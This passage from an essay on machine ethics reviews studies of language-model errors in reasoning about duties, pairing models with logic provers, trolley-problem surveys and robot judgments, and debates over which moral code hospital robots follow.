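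The kinds of error are likely to stay relevant longer than the scores. Many of the faulty programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the largest share of errors (42% to 52%) came from choosing the right rule but encoding the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. A prover can't detect either kind of error because it has only the program to work from.

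### Does "must" always mean a duty?

The misread "should" in the patient's notes resembles an error that Park, Lee and Choi found in language models (*Deontological Keyword Bias*, 2025). They took 445 sentences from a collection about duties and 445 from a collection of everyday situations without duties. One of their examples of a duty is a father updating his children's emergency contact information at school. They asked the models whether each sentence was deontic, both as originally written and with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" added.

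| Model | Everyday sentences judged deontic, original | Everyday sentences judged deontic, with keyword |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% |

"Must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest. The models also missed duties in sentences without a keyword, and GPT-4o recognised only 6% of these. A translator that made both mistakes would miss the father's duty and wrongly assign one to the patient who should be awake by noon.

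People respond to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding a keyword to everyday sentences raised people's average rating from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

Part of the effect may come from how the question was worded. A sentence with "must" in it states an obligation even if nobody has one, so calling it deontic is not clearly a mistake. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models almost never said yes for the everyday sentences, with or without keywords. Several other models still said yes more often when there was a keyword. Keywords made little difference in 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from meeting an obligation and the models had to judge whether the obligation still applied.

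Park and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They add four examples to the prompt. Two are duties from the first collection that contain no keywords, and two are everyday sentences that contain keywords but no duty. They also ask the model to explain its reasoning. On average, the models had judged 88% of everyday sentences with keywords to be deontic. This fell to 41% with the examples alone, and to 28% when the models also had to explain their reasoning. The models still recognised 95% of the sentences about duties.

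GPT-4o's share fell from 62% to 8% in this experiment, though it started lower than the 98% in the earlier one. Even with the correction, Qwen2 classified almost half of the everyday sentences as deontic. The correction helps, but a hospital couldn't rely on it to remove every invented duty.

### Applying rules and finding them

Language models make mistakes when they reason about duties, which is one reason to use a prover. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inferences such as "it is obligatory, so it is permitted". GPT-4o accepted this inference in 57% of cases when given no examples, but it accepted the logically equivalent "it is not permitted, so it is not obligatory" every time.

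But the way the researchers translated permission into English probably explains some of the difference. They used "you can choose to", so one of their "valid" inferences goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected it because "can choose to" suggests that the action is optional, and many English speakers would read it the same way.

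A better reason to use a prover is that its answers, unlike the models', don't depend on how plausible the sentences are. On the same set of deontic inferences, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

Newer models do very well on some simpler tasks. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used a well-known puzzle from psychology. The rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Each of four cards shows whether blood was spilled on one side and whether the nurse wore gloves on the other. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves", and the model has to choose the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "blood" and "no gloves".

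Two open models trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, solved 100% and 98.8% of 80 problems about duties, but only 70% and 60% of those with rules about arbitrary letters and numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, which lacks this training, solved 62.5% of the problems about duties. Many of the weaker models' errors fit a tendency to pick the cards named in the rule even when the rule contains "not".

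In these puzzles, the model already has the rule. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, also tested whether models could get from a broad value to a rule for a particular situation. In one of their cases, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The model has to do two things:

- *Find a precept.* Given the value of sanctity, it has to work out what the value requires of Lucas, such as upholding the sanctity of life.
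- *Apply the precept.* It has to judge whether a possible action, such as helping the patient to die, satisfies or violates the precept.

Applying a precept is deductive, but Galatolo and colleagues describe finding one as abductive, because the model searches for a rule that would make Lucas count as respecting sanctity if he followed it. ACORDA also uses abduction, but its programmers list the possible assumptions in advance, while here the model has to generate the precept.

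The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, none of them trained to reason at length. Qwen 2.5 32B scored highest overall, with 62 out of 100. When it had to write the reasoning itself, it passed 70% of the time when deriving precepts and 97% of the time when applying them. All but one of the other models also did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them.

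These scores come from another language model that the researchers had trained on human ratings, and which was right only 75% of the time in testing. The models also rated reasoning that others had written. Qwen 2.5 32B agreed with people on 39% of the derivations and 71% of the applications, but the derivations had five possible ratings and the applications only two, so random guessing would also agree with people more often on the applications.

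Still, if the difference is real, it weakens the case for this division of labour, because a prover takes over deduction, which the models already do fairly well, and leaves them the harder job of turning values into rules.

### Who checks the premises?

Farjami and colleagues recommend combining language models with provers where reasoning has to be trustworthy, as in law and ethics. But as with the Rensselaer hospital robots, the prover guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't check whether the patient's notes were translated correctly or whether the hospital chose the right guidelines. Another hospital might require a court order before anyone treats a confused patient who refuses, and a prover would also verify the verdict that follows from that rule.

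The arrangement makes the premises easier to inspect. A doctor who sees "f → not-c" can object that some confused patients still understand what they are refusing. That assumption would be harder to find in a fluent paragraph of advice. But she has to be able to read the formulas and compare them with the notes, and she will have little time to do so in an emergency.

Translating the norms in advance can reduce the work. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that splits legal texts into short provisions and has language models translate each into a logic of rules with exceptions. A hospital could have its ethicists and lawyers review such a translation once, before any robot uses it. The language model would then supply only the facts of each case, and a nurse could confirm a short list such as "he refuses", "he needs the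 treatment to survive" and "he is severely confused". This would prevent the model from inventing a duty at the bedside, but the reviewed rules would have to link confusion to competence.

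## How have these systems been tested, and against what standard?

A hospital can approve a machine's rules in advance, a nurse can confirm the facts, and a prover can show that a verdict follows from both, but whether the verdict is right depends on what we compare it with. The standard can be what most people think, what ethicists think, or the program's own rules, since a proof can show that the program follows them.

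The best standard depends partly on what the program is for. Pereira and Saptawijaya hope their work will help cognitive scientists understand morality, help teach it to children, and equip machines to act morally on our behalf. Majority opinion is a sensible standard for a model of how people judge, because that is what the model describes. It is a weaker standard for a machine that acts, since majorities in many societies once accepted slavery. But a moral code that nearly everybody rejects would be hard to live by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes this as a tension between morality's practical and normative sides, both of which affect how closely morality must fit human psychology.

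### How the trolley surveys worked

Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, compared moral judgment to grammar, which people use without being able to state its rules. In three experiments, they asked 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 which actions were permissible. They had predicted the answers from "act trees", which break down an action into a hierarchy of acts. In a trolley case, the tree might go from throwing the switch to turning the trolley to killing the man. The judgments fitted the predictions, and men and women largely agreed. The participants could not state the principles behind their answers, and they often seemed puzzled when a small change of wording changed their intuitions.

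Hauser and colleagues collected a much larger sample through a website between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, though most were from English-speaking ones. Each person read three dilemmas and a control question. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who accepted a death in the control question even though avoiding it had no downside. They compared only each person's first answer, so that one dilemma could not influence the next.

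| Case | Who acts | Share who judged the action permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Denise, a passenger, turns the train | 89% |
| Footbridge | Frank shoves a heavy man | 11% |
| Loop Track | Ned diverts the train towards a heavy man | 56% |
| Man-in-front | Oscar diverts the train towards a heavy object with a man in front of it | 72% |

The very large gap between responses to Bystander and Footbridge is poor evidence for the doctrine of double effect in particular. Frank, in Footbridge, uses a death as a means, but he also touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise, in Bystander, redirects an existing one. A program with a rule against shoving people would match the majority judgment in both cases as well as a program that applied the doctrine.

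Loop Track and Man-in-front differ only in whether the harm is a means, and the shares of people who allowed the action in each case differ by 16 percentage points. This shows that the distinction affects some people's judgments, but not that most people follow the doctrine. Someone who follows it has to allow Oscar's action and condemn Ned's. Only 44% condemned Ned's, so the share who held both views could be anywhere from 16% to 44%.

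Hauser and colleagues also contacted people who had given one of these two verdicts and asked them about the other case, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% gave both verdicts. When people judged both cases in a single session, only 5.8% judged them differently, perhaps because the cases look so similar side by side. A program that allows Oscar's action and forbids Ned's follows the doctrine, but it probably disagrees with most people about at least one of the cases.

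People's explanations are even less useful as a standard. Hauser and colleagues asked people who had approved of Denise's action but not Frank's to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and based the judgment on it. Only 30% of the 330 usable explanations passed this generous test. The rate was 41% among people who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the rest.

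Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects influences people's moral judgments through their beliefs about what the agent intended. They suggest that many patterns in moral judgment come from the ordinary, nonmoral ways people attribute causes and intentions. ACORDA can match people's verdicts by checking for a human body, without attributing causes or intentions as people do.

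### Ned's switch under two standards

The choice of standard matters most for Loop Track. Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to match the verdict "impermissible", which came from John Mikhail's 2007 article *Universal moral grammar*. A small majority in Hauser and colleagues' survey disagreed with that verdict, and so do most moral philosophers, if Otsuka is right.

Reducing each case to one verdict hides how close some cases are. In Hauser and colleagues' data, 61% of women but 49% of men allowed Ned's action, as did 61% of people in their sixties but 48% of those in their twenties. All these groups were more willing to allow Oscar's action than Ned's, but the majority verdict on Ned's action differed between them. A designer might therefore program either a permission or a prohibition, depending on the age of the people surveyed.

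ACORDA can give either answer, depending on how the programmer defines "intentional killing". This flexibility suits Pereira and Saptawijaya's stated aim of a toolkit for "arbitrarily chosen moral rules", but it also means that ACORDA's agreement with one side is not evidence that that side is right.

### What if Hank were a robot?

The people surveyed judged human agents, but experiments have found that people judge robots differently. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) describes two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, in which a human or robot could sacrifice one person to save four, or do nothing. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three further studies, in which people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed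 a human more for acting.

This changes how we should assess ACORDA's answer in Bystander. The program recommends throwing the switch, while most people consider this only permissible. If Hank were a robot, the recommendation might be closer to what people expect. A designer who relies on majority opinion therefore has to ask people what the machine should do, since they may judge a person in its position differently.

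People's judgements of robots depend on more than the number of lives saved. In the earlier dilemmas, the agent could either sacrifice someone or do nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to rescue somebody. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for it. A preference rule that only counts deaths would have the robot rescue the two people instead.

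How differently people judge humans and robots also varies with the situation. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports three studies of a national security dilemma in which people applied the same norms to artificial and human agents but blamed them to different degrees. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) discusses more than 80 experiments in which people judged machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. It reports that the judgments become more alike when people see a machine as having more agency. A survey taken before people have used a robot might therefore give a different standard from one taken a year later.

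Some people may object to a machine deciding at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in areas including medicine, law, the military and driving, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. Someone with this view could agree with every verdict a hospital robot reached and still want a doctor to decide, so showing that the robot's verdicts match people's would not answer the objection.

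### Ethicists, and agreement between principles and cases

Ethicists have usually thought longer about such cases than people who answer an online survey, and they are more likely to notice that two of their judgments conflict. But a designer still has to choose which ethicists to ask, because one who accepts Kamm's triple effect will mark the same program differently on Loop Track than one who accepts only double effect.

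Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a standard that uses both groups. Their approach is a computational version of reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. One of their examples is the matching of kidney donors to patients:

1. Ethicists supply a principle, such as giving kidneys to as many people as possible, and programmers formalise it.
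2. Many allocations help the same number of people, so researchers ask the public which features should break the ties.
3. Suppose the resulting algorithm favours patients in better general health. Tests on patient data may then show that it disadvantages poorer people, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure.
4. The researchers revise the principle or the weights and test the algorithm again.

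Step 3 could catch a harm that neither the ethicists nor the public had thought of, which is an advantage over asking either group once. But more than one set of beliefs can fit together, so two people can each reach an equilibrium and still disagree about whether Ned may divert the trolley. Someone who firmly believes in double effect can give up the judgment that he may, while someone who is sure of that judgment can replace double effect with triple effect.

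### Forty-eight ethical machines

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight research libraries for work on the subject, with no date limit. They selected 37 of the 706 results, which probably included duplicates, then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors. The final list has 49 papers describing 48 systems, both rule-based and learned.

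The number of systems tested by 2020 may be smaller than the survey's count, because a paper could qualify by describing a system in enough detail for somebody else to build it. But the survey leaves out theses, whole books and papers on how ethics might emerge among simulated agents, so it doesn't cover the whole field.

Experts can hardly agree on whether a program implements a moral theory correctly if they cannot agree on which theory it implements, and even that was difficult to decide. When Tolmeijer and colleagues classified papers by moral theory, the two philosophers and one computer scientist doing the work still disagreed on four papers after several rounds. The team also contacted 45 of the systems' creators to check the classifications. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor.

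Four of the systems from the earlier sections show how different the tests are.

| System | Test | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| ACORDA | nine trolley programs | the verdict of most people |
| Rensselaer simulation of double effect | two trolley cases | the formal conditions of the doctrine |
| Pac-Man's supervisor | 1,000 games for each version | few violations of a written norm |
| Dargasz's rescue agent | three situations after training | the ranking taught by a programmed judge |

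Only the Pac-Man games produced situations that the researchers had not chosen. This matters because people who write both the rules and the test cases tend to overlook the same things in both.

The last three tests all measure obedience in some form. A proof of obedience can cover cases that a sample misses, including those about which nobody has an opinion yet, but it works equally well for bad rules. An engineer could prove that a hospital robot always obeys a code that requires it to end a recovering patient's life support. Comparing the robot's verdicts with people's opinions would expose that code at once, although it might miss a rare combination of facts in which a good code goes wrong. A machine that acts in a hospital needs both kinds of test because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

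### Can general rules capture moral judgment?

Some philosophers think that no list of rules could be right, whatever the test. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, argue that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. Their main argument has three steps:

1. A fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another.
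2. A general rule gives a fact the same moral weight wherever it occurs.
3. So general rules will misjudge some situations.

The first step is plausible. The pleasure a joke would give is usually a reason to tell it, but pleasure in somebody's humiliation makes the joke worse. Ann's promise is normally a reason to meet Ben, but it may be no reason if he got it by threatening her.

Horty replies that default rules do not fit the second step. One rule can make a promise a reason to act, and another can cancel that reason when there was a threat. The effect of the promise then varies with the situation, although every rule is general. This seems a good answer to the argument as stated, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the list of exceptions, and a particularist will expect there to always be another.

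How much this matters depends on the machine's job. A robot that only records doses may need few exceptions, and its programmers can add new ones as they find them. A robot that decides when to override a patient's refusal will meet far more varied cases. MedEthEx extends a few judgments to cases nobody has judged, which is the kind of generalisation that particularists distrust.

Particularism is a stronger objection to logic-based systems than to learned ones, because a neural network does not need a rule that someone can write down and can, at least in principle, respond to irregular combinations of details. But a network also has to generalise from its training examples to new cases. If moral reasons vary without any pattern, good answers to a thousand test cases are little evidence that either a network or a set of rules will answer the next one well.

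### Missing facts

The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in 2014 that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. His reasons include the limits of computation and the complexity of the world, which can leave a machine without the knowledge its principles require. Applying double effect on the footbridge, for example, requires Ian to know whether the man's body would stop the trolley. A robot that is meant to respect a refusal of treatment needs to know whether the patient understands what he is refusing.

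Designers of logical systems can accept much of this. Bringsjord and colleagues would have their robot consult people when it cannot reach a verdict, and other designers use probabilities, as in the jury program. Both approaches are more sensible than having the machine guess, though neither supplies the missing fact.

The objection applies to every method. If nothing in its input reveals that a patient is confused, a network trained on thousands of refusals cannot respond to the confusion either. Logic has an additional difficulty because it can use only facts that someone has put into its vocabulary, while a network might detect confusion from a recording of the patient's voice. But a logical system can identify the premise it lacks and ask a nurse about it, unless its programmer has used default negation to treat the missing fact as false.

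Brundage also argued that solving machine ethics technically would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society. A thief, for instance, would have no reason to install a moral code in his robot. This limit applies to any method of building ethical machines, including better logics.

### Choosing the code

Somebody has to decide which moral rules a machine follows, and no theorem prover can make that moral decision. Bringsjord and colleagues leave it to the people in charge of the machine, and Pereira and Saptawijaya leave it to the users of their toolkit. This fairly reflects what a logic can do, but it gives a hospital no way to choose whose code to adopt and doesn't give its patients a say.

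The designers of learned systems make the same choice less visibly when they choose the training examples, the rewards and the people who judge the answers. The experiments by Malle and colleagues suggest that even asking about "a robot" instead of "a person" could change the labels for the same dilemma. A written rule at least lets a patient's family see what the hospital chose and object to it.

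Some critics would avoid the choice by keeping such machines out of use. According to Awad and colleagues, van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills. Defenders reply that a shortage of carers will bring robots into hospitals and nursing homes anyway, where they will face moral trade-offs even if no one has programmed them to reason about them. Awad and colleagues see a reason to build in moral reasoning if it would reduce harm and better protect patients' autonomy, though they do not think the machines are good just because they are inevitable.

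A narrower proposal is to forbid machines to act on their own wherever people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that not acting is also a moral choice, and that society would lose the benefits of machines such as self-driving cars. The proposal works best when a person can take over in time. A care robot can wait for a doctor before it gives a disputed treatment. But if a patient stops breathing and his family disagree about reviving him, he will die while the robot waits for them to agree.
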